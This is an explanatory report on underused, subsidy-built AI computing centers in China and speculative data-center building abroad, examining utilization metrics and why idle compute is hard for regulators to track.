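# Overbuilt and Idle Data Centers as a Source of Unmonitored Compute

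## What idle compute is and what oversight would have to see

Idle compute is installed AI processing power that is wholly or partly unused. Compute means the capacity to train or run AI models, measured in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time. Some corporate server rooms and firms that rent out chips have idle compute, but it is most visible in China, where local governments subsidized a wave of data centers for AI work, known there as computing centers (*zhisuan zhongxin*). Many of these centers have few customers. Most commentary treats them as a waste of money, but they also matter for AI oversight because several laws and proposals try to track who trains powerful models by tracking large amounts of compute.

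Suppose a city owns a data center with about a thousand AI chips and almost no customers. The city still has to pay to run it. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), an analysis from the Shanghai news site Guancha, describes a real center of that size in western China that costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run. A broker offers to rent most of the city's data center for three months at a low price, for a client the broker would rather not name. City officials would know that they had a tenant. Whether anyone else would know depends on what "idle" and "unmonitored" mean, and on who is asking.

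### Chips, clusters and landlords

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic inside AI models. Examples are Huawei's Ascend and Nvidia's H100, which is called a graphics processor (GPU) because it developed from chips for graphics. Chinese sources call an AI chip a "card", so a card-hour is one chip available or in use for one hour. A typical server holds eight chips, and a cluster is a set of servers wired together so they can work on one job.

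Two sites with the same number of idle chips may have quite different amounts of usable compute, depending on how the chips are connected and how jobs are assigned to them. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results after every batch of data, over special links inside the server and a fast network between servers. 观察者网 estimates that a cluster of 1,000 chips with low-bandwidth links and crude scheduling may get less done than 200 well-tuned ones. Careless placement can also slow a well-connected cluster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the slowdown at two to three times when a 512-chip cluster assigns servers to a job at random.

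Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of the strongest models do not own the chips they use. A company that owns chips can put them in someone else's building and pay for floor space, power and cooling, which is called colocation. A company without chips can rent time on them over the internet from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, or from a neocloud, a firm whose main business is renting out AI chips, often bought with borrowed money. The city in the example has become a small cloud provider, perhaps unintentionally.

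### Why regulators reach for compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the standard account of why compute is useful for governing AI. Large numbers of chips need large buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and very few firms make advanced chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* could estimate a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents largely from the sales of five vendors (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories making advanced chips. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties, since anyone who obtains a copy can make another at almost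 no cost.

The 2024 paper acknowledges that compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that any threshold will need revising as training methods improve. Idle capacity raises doubts about a different part of its argument, that people can be denied access to compute. Whoever possesses the chips has the power to refuse a user, and the owner of an idle data center has a strong financial reason not to.

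How much compute warrants a regulator's attention is a matter of choice, and proposed thresholds differ widely. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, called for reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, housed in a single data center with links above 100 gigabits per second. At the H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 100,000 chips. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, would require registration of clusters of about 16 H100-equivalents or more. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives the draft's other limit as 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. The draft also treats chips as a single cluster if they share a site, if a network lets them run workloads together, or if links of more than 25 gigabits per second join them. If its chips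 match the H100, the city's hall is far below the executive order's threshold but has about sixty times the compute at which the draft treaty would require registration.

### Three things that reports call idle

Some "idle data centers" contain no chips. They have floor space, cooling and perhaps a power connection, but they cannot compute anything until chips are installed. An owner may also buy chips before a hall has power for them. Those chips are unusable while in storage, but they matter to anyone tracking sales because they can be moved to a site that has electricity.

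Chips that an owner has installed but not rented, by contrast, are usable compute, and the owner can hand over a whole block of them for weeks. The city in the example has chips like these, as do the sellers in The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* (2026), which describes a sudden excess of supply.

Other chips are assigned to users who barely use them. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, recorded activity every tenth of a second on a Princeton University cluster of 319 Nvidia A100 chips. Over ten days in fall 2024, 150 users submitted 7,399 jobs. The cluster used 29% of its computing capacity and 16% of its chip memory, yet jobs that needed more than one chip waited a median of two days in the queue. Each job held whole chips however little it used them, so the cluster was full even though most of its capacity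 was idle. In a VentureBeat survey of 385 respondents, covered in 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), 79% said their companies' chips sit idle at least half the time, although some firms may be deliberately keeping a reserve for busy periods.

An outsider can use this slack, but less easily. Much of it is in fractions of a chip or gaps between jobs, and the tenant, who controls access, would have to sublet it or install software that lets several jobs share one chip. Tenants with more chips than they need can sublet entire servers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* (2026) cites brokers who see AI startups doing this quietly.

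### One center, five percentages

Utilization is the share of capacity in use. People measure it in at least five ways, listed by 观察者网: racks filled, machines powered, chip load, effective training throughput and paid hours. These measures can differ widely for the same data center, as a hypothetical example shows.

Say the city built 100 racks, each with room for two eight-chip servers, so that a full hall would hold 1,600 chips. It has filled 60 racks, which makes 120 servers and 960 chips. Staff keep 90 of the servers switched on, or 720 chips. One tenant pays for 240 chips around the clock to train a model. The other 480 powered chips run free trials and the city's own test jobs. Over a 30-day month the figures come out like this:

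| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racks filled | 60 racks with equipment, of 100 built | 60% |
| Machines powered | 90 servers switched on, of 120 installed | 75% |
| Chip load | Time the powered chips spend executing anything | 40% |
| Effective training throughput | The tenant's useful operations, against its chips' theoretical maximum | 18% |
| Paid hours | 172,800 card-hours billed, of 691,200 installed | 25% |

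The chip-load figure of 40% is an average over all 720 chips. The tenant's 240 chips are active 90% of the time and the other 480 only 15%. Activity can overstate how much of a chip is in use, however. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) describes the usual reading as the fraction of an interval in which the chip is executing some program, regardless of how much work it does. An A100 has 108 processing units, and Sheinberg and colleagues point out that Nvidia's standard tool can report 100% when a job occupies only one of them.

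Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word). The pass that makes the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the pass that corrects the model takes roughly four. If the tenant's model has 40 billion parameters, each token takes 240 billion operations, so at 200,000 tokens per second the tenant gets 4.8 × 10^16 useful operations per second. The chips have a peak of 10^15 operations per second each and 2.4 × 10^17 combined, so the model FLOPs utilization, the ratio of useful operations to peak, is 20%. Restarts and repairs take up 10% of the month, which lowers the month's average to 18%.

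Chips running at 18% of their theoretical throughput are still busy, and nobody else can rent the other 82%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises engineers to aim for more than 40% in training, and a run at 45% would meet that target while still losing over half of its theoretical speed to such things as memory delays and communication. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives medians of 13.7% and 7.7% for two later stages of training on Nvidia's B300 chips. The lower figure is for the stage with very long texts, and some of the drop may come from the report's formula, which leaves out attention operations, the part of the work that grows fastest with text length.

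The same distinction helps interpret a formula that circulates in China. 虎嗅网's *中国智算中心GPU利用率不足30%* (2026) reports that Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud explains the country's often-quoted 30% by multiplying nominal compute by 0.6 for how fast the chips run and by 0.5 for how fully loaded they are. Taken at face value, 50 of the 70 missing percentage points come from chips without enough work, which another user might take over, and the other 20 come from work running slowly. The rival Chinese figure of 36.8% is a different quantity, card-hours used divided by card-hours available.

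Someone promoting the invented center could truthfully report a figure of 75%. A critic could multiply the tenant's 240 chips by 18%, divide by the 1,600 the hall was built for, and report less than 3%. The useful number for oversight is the 720 installed chips that nobody pays for, or 518,400 card-hours a month. Invoices alone would not show what those chips are doing, because the free trials and test jobs use them without producing a bill. An off-the-books tenant would also produce chip activity with no matching invoice, so an auditor would need both activity logs and invoices to notice it. The industry is moving toward finer measures for its own reasons. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) quotes Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, who wants separate rates for chips racked, chips allocated and chips effectively used.

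### Unmonitored in what respect, and by whom

Compute can escape oversight because nobody knows where it is. Parshall borrows the arms-control term "completeness" for the task of accounting for every chip that could train a model, which can be hard when the amounts are small. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and expect that a state could hide a site of that size. The subsidized Chinese centers are mostly easy to find. Local governments record them as infrastructure projects and publicize them to attract investors, so the location of an idle hall may be public.

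Knowing which building holds the chips does not reveal who is renting them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, observed that American cloud companies then had no duty to verify who their customers were, although they bill in chip-hours and so know how much each account consumes. Epoch AI's public estimates provide a fair amount of information about who owns the world's AI chips, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers actual use by only five developers. A broker would make the customer harder to identify, since the city's contract and invoices would both carry the broker's name.

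A landlord who knows the customer may still not know the workload. Parshall calls this second task, checking that the chips do what their owner has declared, "correctness". *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a way to estimate how many operations chips perform from counters built into the hardware, without looking at the tenant's software. A landlord could compare that estimate with a training threshold, but couldn't tell from it whether the tenant is training a language model or simulating proteins. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), virtualization, the software that lets several tenants share machines, makes monitoring harder still because it separates the observer from the low-level signals that would tie compute use to a particular user.

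Each of these gaps also depends on who is looking. China's central authorities have begun to connect the country's capacity. 郭 (2026) counts 578 pools of compute in 31 provinces already linked to national nodes, in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, a commentary in the business daily Yicai. But in November 2026 the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), in *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), urged the government to bring existing data centers fully into one dispatch system so that idle compute could be found, called on and billed, which implies that officials could not yet find all of it.

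Even if Beijing kept a perfect register, Washington would learn nothing from it unless Beijing shared it. American officials might learn from tender notices or satellite images that the city's hall exists, but not know who rents it. An international inspector would start with less, because no treaty yet gives anyone a right to enter. Under the draft treaty, the city would have to register its 960 chips, and an inspector could count them in an afternoon. The inspector would need the city's contracts, the broker's client list and some record of the work done on the chips to learn who was using them and for what.

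## How China's subsidized computing centers came to stand underused

China's idle computing centers grew partly out of an energy policy. In 2022 the central government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing (*dongshu xisuan*), a program to shift data-center work from the coast, where most of the customers are, to inland provinces with cheaper electricity. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an analysis in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, puts some western solar power at 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with as much as 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. Western sites also need less cooling. The plan was to send work that could wait to the west and keep work that needed an instant response near its users. The government wanted data centers to use more than 60% of their capacity.

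The program had eight hubs, but other provinces with cheap power wanted a share. Shaanxi, which was not a hub, built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one. Local governments offered subsidies, tax breaks and lower rents, and in 2023 some began giving companies vouchers to spend on compute. National targets added to the pressure to build. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other agencies, set goals for 2023, 2024 and 2025 and called for more "intelligent compute", meaning capacity for AI.

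State investment in computing centers then jumped from a little over 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion yuan in 2024, according to government procurement documents reviewed by Reuters (2025). Private money came in too. MIT Technology Review (2025) followed Xiao Li, a real estate contractor who moved into data-center projects in 2023. At the peak, traders in Li's circle could sell a single Nvidia H100 on the black market for up to 200,000 yuan, about $28,000. By early 2025, the mood in Li's chat groups had reversed. "It seems like everyone is selling, but few are buying," Li said, a remark repeated in TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*.

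### Why a city builds without customers

Computing centers may stand underused because officials do what their superiors reward. *全国500座智算中心* (刘, 2026), an analysis on the business site 虎嗅网, starts from Beijing's goal of self-sufficiency in compute. Local officials cannot easily show their superiors a capability like that, but they can show a computing center's investment total, rack count and opening ceremony. Local governments therefore answer for money invested, racks installed, rated speed and progress against the plan. The center's operator later has to worry about card-hours sold, cluster stability and the cost of producing a million tokens. In 刘's account, nothing reliably connects the two sets of measures.

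Cities also copy one another. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 mention AI in their current five-year plans. Local governments and companies issued 458 tenders related to computing centers in 2024. Some of the builders were very small. For example, Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan.

The financing makes it easy to build first and look for customers later. According to 观察者网, a city can register a computing center as digital infrastructure and put it on the balance sheet of a state-owned company. The company can then use the project to obtain policy funds and bank loans, and the city can show it to investors. None of this requires a tenant. The cost falls mostly on local financing platforms, the companies through which Chinese cities borrow, which 刘 notes were already deep in debt. Sitting unused for a few years also does more harm to a computing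 center than to a road, because the chips become outdated.

Insiders saw the problem early. In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, a government research body, warned that many places were building to suit suppliers' sales plans rather than demand. Che's *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post report from later that year, quotes the warning and an employee of a chip start-up who said provinces gave little thought to how a center would operate once built. A project manager at a server company told Reuters builders expected the government and state-owned firms to become the buyers. Much of this testimony is anonymous, but it comes from several parts of the industry and fits the record of cancellations. Reuters found 11 canceled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months before July 2025.

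The number of centers built in the rush depends on what counts as one. Reuters quotes an official who put the number of licensed computing centers at 7,000 or more, which must include many ordinary data centers. For AI centers, TechRadar gives more than 500 announced projects and at least 150 completed by the end of 2024. By June 2026, more than 500 were in use and nearly 400 others were planned or under construction, according to 刘. Investment figures vary even more. 虎嗅网 reports a total of over 430 billion yuan for 128 projects in the first quarter of 2025 alone, about 17 times the state spending that Reuters found for all of 2024. The larger figure probably includes the full planned cost of each project, with both public and private money and some not yet spent.

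### From training to inference

Builders in 2023 and 2024 expected their customers to train large models. Training can happen almost anywhere with power and a good internal network, so remote sites looked suitable. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 performed about as well as the leading American reasoning model of the time at lower cost, and anyone could download it. Many companies concluded that they could adapt an existing model, or just run one (called inference), instead of training a large model from scratch.

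*智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) describes demand shifting from over 70% training to over 70% inference. The report comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT relied on forecasts rather than its own measurements, citing in a footnote the bank Barclays and the market research firm IDC, which expected inference to take 72.6% of China's AI compute in 2025.

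Inference is often run near users to reduce latency, the delay before data arrives. Eastern Data, Western Computing set a target of at most 20 milliseconds by 2025, but the project manager who spoke to Reuters said that many western facilities still missed it. 郭 gives a delay of 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, which is far too long for self-driving vehicles but matters little for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer. Distance therefore rules out only some inference work and cannot by itself explain why a western center has no customers.

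According to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), training a large foundation model takes a high-end cluster of around 10,000 chips, but a center of about 100 petaFLOPS is enough for inference or for training models with up to some tens of billions of parameters. That is about 100 H100 chips, each rated at roughly one petaFLOPS (10^15 operations per second). Many small centers have that much hardware, so size does not explain why they are underused. They often lack the staff and software to turn the hardware into a service. 郭 compares their owners to property developers who finish a building and wait for someone to rent it, while customers increasingly want to hand over a task and get back a result.

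### Where the idle figures come from

Four figures dominate discussion of the glut, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Origin | Date | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% idle | Chinese news outlets, relayed by MIT Technology Review | March 2025 | Newly built computing capacity |
| 20–30% used | Four unnamed people, in Reuters | July 2025 | "Utilization", with no measure specified |
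| About 30% used | Research institute of Inspur, a server maker | In the press by mid-2026 | Average use of compute at AI centers nationwide |
| 36.8% used | CAICT, as quoted in the Chinese press | Data for 2025 | Card-hours used, out of card-hours available |

The 80% figure was already second-hand when it reached English-speaking readers, and in 2025 it referred only to new capacity. It was later applied to data centers in general. *Beyond the Benchmarks*, a JPMorgan report, said that by some estimates as many as 80% of China's data centers might be idle, and that sentence spread through Chinese AI circles in mid-2026. 观察者网 objected that the bank's version lumps together ordinary server hosting, cloud computing, supercomputers and AI centers, which have little in common, but accepted in the same article that many local AI centers are badly underused.

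The figure in Reuters is an estimate from four people with knowledge of the industry. They may well have been right, but one might have meant the share of racks in use and another the load on the chips. Other outlets have since cited the figure as supporting evidence without adding new measurements. 观察者网 lists it beside Inspur's number, and The Strategist applies it to some western centers.

Inspur calculated its 30% figure itself, and press accounts give the result without the method. The figure is weaker support for the "under 30%" given by Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud than 虎嗅网 suggests in treating it as independent confirmation. Zhang, who spoke at an industry conference in Shanghai, put load alone at 50% and reached his lower figure by also subtracting for slow-running chips.

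The card-hour figure has the clearest definition, but its source is hard to trace. Both 虎嗅网 and 刘 credit it to CAICT without naming a publication. CAICT's April 2026 report discusses the card-hour as a unit for trading compute but does not include the figure. 郭 presents the figure, 36.8%, alongside statistics for June 2026, although it describes 2025, and contrasts it with an expected vacancy rate of 1% for North American data centers. But vacancy measures unrented space, and chips in a fully rented building can still be idle.

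CAICT's own report from November 2025 is more cautious. Its preface gives no national percentage and states only that load varies widely between centers, above all among those that local governments or state-owned platforms built. That is probably the best-supported claim of all, and an inspector can learn very little about any particular hall from a national average.

### What 2.4 billion card-hours amount to

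According to the CAICT data, Chinese AI centers had about 3.8 billion card-hours available in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion. That leaves 2.4 billion. A year has 8,760 hours, so the unused time equals about 274,000 cards running without a break all year:

2,400,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 274,000

The full 3.8 billion hours correspond to about 434,000 cards. The idle share is equivalent to 274,000 of them never being used, but it would be the same if all 434,000 stood idle for about 15 hours a day. The unused hours may also be spread across hundreds of sites, and hours spread that way can't be used like a single cluster to train one large model.

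The amount of compute depends most on the type of card. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, or the rated speed of about 1,000 H100s, so 274,000 cards as fast as the H100 would provide about 274 EFLOPS. Cards a third as fast would provide only about 91 EFLOPS, and even less if their software is poor. The card-hour statistic counts every card equally, whether it is a new Nvidia chip or a domestic one that few engineers know how to program.

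The count also seems to leave out much of the country. *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (China Central Television, 2026) reported an official AI capacity of 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, which implies about 790 EFLOPS in mid-2025. If 434,000 cards had supplied all of that, the average card would have been nearly twice as fast as an H100, and few chips in China came close to that speed. If the average card instead had half the H100's speed, China would have had about 1.6 million cards, and the CAICT figure would cover a little over a quarter of them. The missing cards might belong to large cloud companies that use their own chips and never rent them out, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this. In any case, multiplying national capacity by 63.2% to estimate idle capacity would be a mistake.

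Capacity has also grown so quickly that any utilization figure from 2025 is out of date. The National Data Administration counted 1,590 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic at the end of that year, according to *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (赵, 2026). The total had reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). If the two totals use the same rating, China added the equivalent of about a million H100s in nine months. The totals don't show whether the added chips lowered utilization or went to customers who were already waiting for them.

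### The shortage

Many customers were waiting for compute. Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, told investors that almost no card in the company's cloud servers was idle, as 刘 reports. Alibaba rents out compute, so it has reason to say this, but its spending also suggests that demand was high. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the year before, and that all three spent more cash than they brought in. These companies would presumably rent idle chips from local governments if the chips suited them.

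李 (2026) reports in *从1000亿到500万亿* that Chinese AI services handled about 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 and about 500 trillion a day in June 2026. Tokens are only a loose measure of compute, since a small model needs far less compute per token than a large one, but a 5,000-fold increase in demand would use up a lot of spare capacity if the work could run on it.

Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, not counting another 20 gigawatts with scheduled completion dates. They call "China is empty" a lazy assumption, but they also find high vacancy and landlords who compete hard on price. Both findings can be true because the study covers the whole data-center industry, much of which grew up serving small customers rather than AI companies. They describe overbuilding and vacancy alongside a shortage of capacity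 for AI. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of all delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it. The study measures the capacity of buildings and their power supply, so vacancy mostly means unrented space rather than idle chips.

郭's estimate of a 17% shortage in high-end compute probably doesn't measure unmet demand. It compares the June capacity of 2,185 EFLOPS with an estimated 2026 demand of 2,576.5 EFLOPS. *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布* (赵, 2026), which summarizes a report by IDC and Inspur, gives the same 2,576.5 as a forecast of China's capacity in 2026, a level China passed in September. If 郭's number comes from that forecast, as seems likely, the gap is between supply in June and forecast supply in December.

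Chip production figures are stronger evidence of a shortage. 刘 estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 on its most advanced production line, while Chinese buyers want at least 4.2 million. US export controls limit how many chips buyers can import to fill the gap. Chinese technology companies also rent chips abroad, including hundreds of thousands from Western cloud providers by Everlyn and colleagues' estimate.

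### Why idle chips do not relieve the shortage

Compute is not interchangeable the way electricity is. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes a shortage of advanced capacity while lower-tier capacity lies underused, partly because of software. According to 郭, centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips have more business than they can handle, while most centers with lesser brands are idle. Hardware also varies in how well it holds its value. 虎嗅网 warns that AI equipment may become obsolete in under two years, but 郭 reports that some high-end cards have kept 70% of their original price after five years of use.

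The difference lies largely in software. Most AI engineers write for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and for the many tools that depend on it. Moving a model to another brand can mean rewriting code, tuning individual operations and retraining staff. 观察者网 points out that a customer has to weigh these costs against the savings from cheap chip time, which may be smaller. Officials tacitly ordered many government-backed projects to prefer domestic chips, as Che reported in 2024, and a former manager at the AI company SenseTime said that domestic chips worked only with certain models. In a center that mixes several brands, it is also hard to make the chips work together on a single job.

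Size and internal links divide the market again. China had 42 clusters of 10,000 or more chips at the end of 2025, and only clusters of roughly that class suit the training of the largest models. A company that needs 10,000 closely linked chips gains nothing from ten separate halls of 1,000. 郭's breakdown by size is less tidy than this would suggest, however:

| Size of center | Reported use |
|---|---|
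| 10,000 chips or more | Over 70% of racks filled, but servers only 25–40% used |
| About 1,000 chips, leading projects | 60–85% |
| About 1,000 chips, most state-owned and western projects | 25–45% |
| Under 500 chips | No percentage given; price wars and mostly continuing losses |

The biggest clusters have lower utilization than the best medium-sized ones, possibly because large sites open in stages and take years to fill. 郭 notes a high risk of losses in their first two or three years. The figures also mix measures of utilization, so small differences between the rows mean little. A center's operator seems to matter more than its size. Telecom carriers and public cloud companies together hold 53% of the market and are profitable or becoming so. Smaller commercial operators and local state platforms account for most of the idle capacity.

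Geography adds to the mismatch. Western China had 32.6% of the country's AI capacity in June 2026 but only an estimated 11% of demand, while the east had 55.9% of capacity and 74% of demand. If total demand had matched total supply, the west's surplus would have been about 470 EFLOPS. Eastern Data, Western Computing intended some imbalance so that western machines could do eastern work, but too little of that work was sent west. The Strategist blames delay, a lack of fiber-optic cable, the cost of sending data and a shortage of skilled workers.

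Data centers in remote places can fill up when other conditions are right. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap electricity, is close enough to Beijing to attract big technology companies. Its operating and planned data centers totaled 12.5 gigawatts in June 2026. 刘 describes this as more than tenfold growth from the 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025, but the larger figure includes sites that have not been built. The boom is still evidence that inland centers don't fail simply because they are inland.

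The amount of idle capacity also varies by time of day. Zheng Zheng, the network manager who wants separate rates for racked and used chips, told a Shanghai conference that capacity is tight at busy hours and idle at others, with no off-peak prices to even out the load. Yicai Global, which reported the speech, quotes Zheng as saying that surplus and shortage "exist at the same time, which is the real problem."

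If the example city's 960 chips are a minor domestic brand on a slow network, Alibaba will not want them, even while it is turning customers away. If they are H100s, the data center probably will not stay idle for long. Idle chips are therefore likely to be worse on average than chips in use, although poor management and poor business contacts can leave good chips idle too.

### Beijing's limits on new building

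The central government has tried to slow construction without giving up on growth. In early 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, began a national review of the sector. Reuters reported that the agency applied closer scrutiny to projects planned after March 20, 2025, and banned local governments from taking part in small projects. A person familiar with the review said the agency also meant to require an agreement from a buyer of the compute and a minimum rate of use. Requiring a buyer's agreement would address the main problem, because a city could no longer build before finding customers.

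President Xi Jinping also publicly rebuked local officials. "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" Xi asked at a Communist Party meeting, naming AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The Strategist also cites rules that data centers should reach at least 60% utilization and that a city whose existing centers run below 50% should not get new large ones. The example city could pass both tests if utilization is measured by the share of machines powered on (75%), but fail both if it is measured by the share of hours paid for (25%).

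In 2026 policy shifted further toward managing centers already built. By July the planning agency had tightened the rules for new large and very large centers and was steering underused ones toward consolidation, according to 虎嗅网. In September the industry ministry's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, called for "orderly" construction and a system of large hubs, regional centers and small sites close to users. The ministry's five-year plan for the communications industry, which runs to 2030, calls for automatic monitoring of compute and better matching of supply with demand. Officials have also approved 17 regional nodes for a national network that would share and sell capacity.

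Monitoring matters because Beijing did not know exactly what computing resources it had. In *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, Xinhua (2026) acknowledged that the buildup had problems with scattered sites, unclear counts of resources and slow monitoring. It also said that the national platform now connects to systems in all 31 provinces and can track capacity and its operation. The Economic Daily's appeal two months later suggests that the connection may not reach every data hall.

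Other policies have the opposite effect. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) examines the five-year energy plan that Beijing released in late June. The plan treats computing as a source of electricity demand that can absorb surplus wind and solar power, most of which is in the north and west. Planners who want to use up electricity have a reason to approve a remote data center even if its chips would be more useful elsewhere. Since November 2025, data centers with Chinese-made chips have also been eligible for electricity subsidies of up to 50%, which lowers the cost of running hardware that customers avoid. When the industry ministry announced the 2,592 EFLOPS in October 2026, it planned next to expand computing facilities faster and improve their quality.

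Local governments are still building. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *Backlash vs boom* that Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, plans to spend 100 billion yuan on a data and computing park by 2030. That is about four times the state investment that Reuters counted for the whole country in 2024. Jiashan, a county on the edge of Shanghai, has opened the first half of a 5 billion yuan center with a capacity of 15 EFLOPS. Both places are much closer to customers than the western sites built in the first rush, although Jiashan's center is mainly for training AI models and developing drugs, which could have been done in the west.

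## Speculative building and unsold servers outside China

Developers outside China also build data centers before they have firm customers, even when no government tells them to. Good sites, grid connections and advanced chips are scarce, so a company that waits for a signed contract may have nothing to offer the customer. If no customer comes, or one leaves early, the developer may be left with an empty hall or with stranded capacity, meaning installed chips that no one is paying to use. Totals for planned or approved capacity often include empty halls.

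### Empty halls and dark chips

Speculative projects often start by reserving electricity. A Shanghai-based source who used to manage a data center project in Malaysia told Singapore's Straits Times that operators may have signed up for large amounts of power ahead of future AI demand, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The profit from locking in an energy price could exceed the penalty for leaving the power unused. Such projects add to a country's planned capacity but may never have chips installed.

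Chips can also arrive before a data center has the power to run them. Amazon is allegedly taking in billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month although some of its sites have no electricity for them, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Long delivery times give buyers a reason to order early. New orders for Nvidia's B300, its top graphics processor, take 26 to 40 weeks, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). A buyer who waits for power before ordering could have an empty hall for more than half a year. Chips without power would appear in sales records but not in measurements of electricity use, so the two methods of tracking compute would give different estimates.

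### Chips as collateral

A neocloud often buys its chips with a loan secured on the chips. If the company stops paying, the lender can take the chips and sell them. Hardware financed this way is installed and probably running, and the risk is that rent stops covering the repayments.

Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that rents for the B300 chip fell 24% between mid-October and late November on an index of rental deals kept by the firm Ornn. Suppose a neocloud that has rented out every chip spends 50% of its revenue on loan payments and another 20% on electricity, space and staff. If market rents then fall by 24% and one chip in ten has no renter, revenue drops to 0.76 × 0.9 = 68.4% of its old level, which is less than the 70% needed to cover costs. However, a fall in market rents hurts a company only as its contracts come up for renewal, and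 companies that planned their loans around the lower rents of 2025 can absorb some of the loss.

Lenders to building owners take a different risk, which is that a major tenant will leave. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) describes developers who sign a long lease with a big customer and borrow against the expected rent. DayOne, a Singapore data center company, raised about $3.67 billion in October 2026 to expand in the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor. One customer supplied 69% of its revenue in the first half of the year, and the top two together supplied 84.3%. Reuters presumes that the largest is ByteDance. If that customer left, DayOne would still have its buildings and debts but might not have any chips.

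Documented defaults by neoclouds are hard to find. Shares in two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, fell 11% in one day in late November, but that shows only that investors were worried. In Southeast Asia, the problems have begun to affect lending. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that lenders, citing due diligence, delayed a loan extension for a company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese clients. 虎嗅网's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026) adds that some loans for projects in the region are frozen. 刘 names one company that did run out of money, Nongshang Environment (农尚环境), but it is in China. It stopped all work at a computing center in Guangzhou early in 2026.

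Any prediction of where a bankrupt neocloud's chips would go is therefore mostly conjecture. A lender would probably prefer to leave a working cluster in place and bring in a new operator, because the cluster could then earn rent immediately. If no operator wanted the whole cluster, the lender might sell it in pieces through brokers, and anyone trying to track the chips would have to follow many small sales.

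### The overhang of November 2026

Unsold servers became news in the last week of November. The Information's report on falling rental rates describes a build-out based for years on the assumption that demand for Nvidia's chips was insatiable. Later reports identify several kinds of seller but mostly give prices, not quantities.

Asian neoclouds that expected Chinese customers are one source of unsold servers. Ronit Jain, the chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for AI compute, told Bloomberg that all the neoclouds in Asia-Pacific that sell to companies such as Tencent have excess capacity. "They're trying to broker it into the US," Jain said, in remarks that Stan relays. Liquid Compute says it tracks more than 200 data center companies, so Jain may be well informed, but his company also benefits from talk of sellers looking for buyers. He gave no quantities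 and declined to name the sellers or the buyers.

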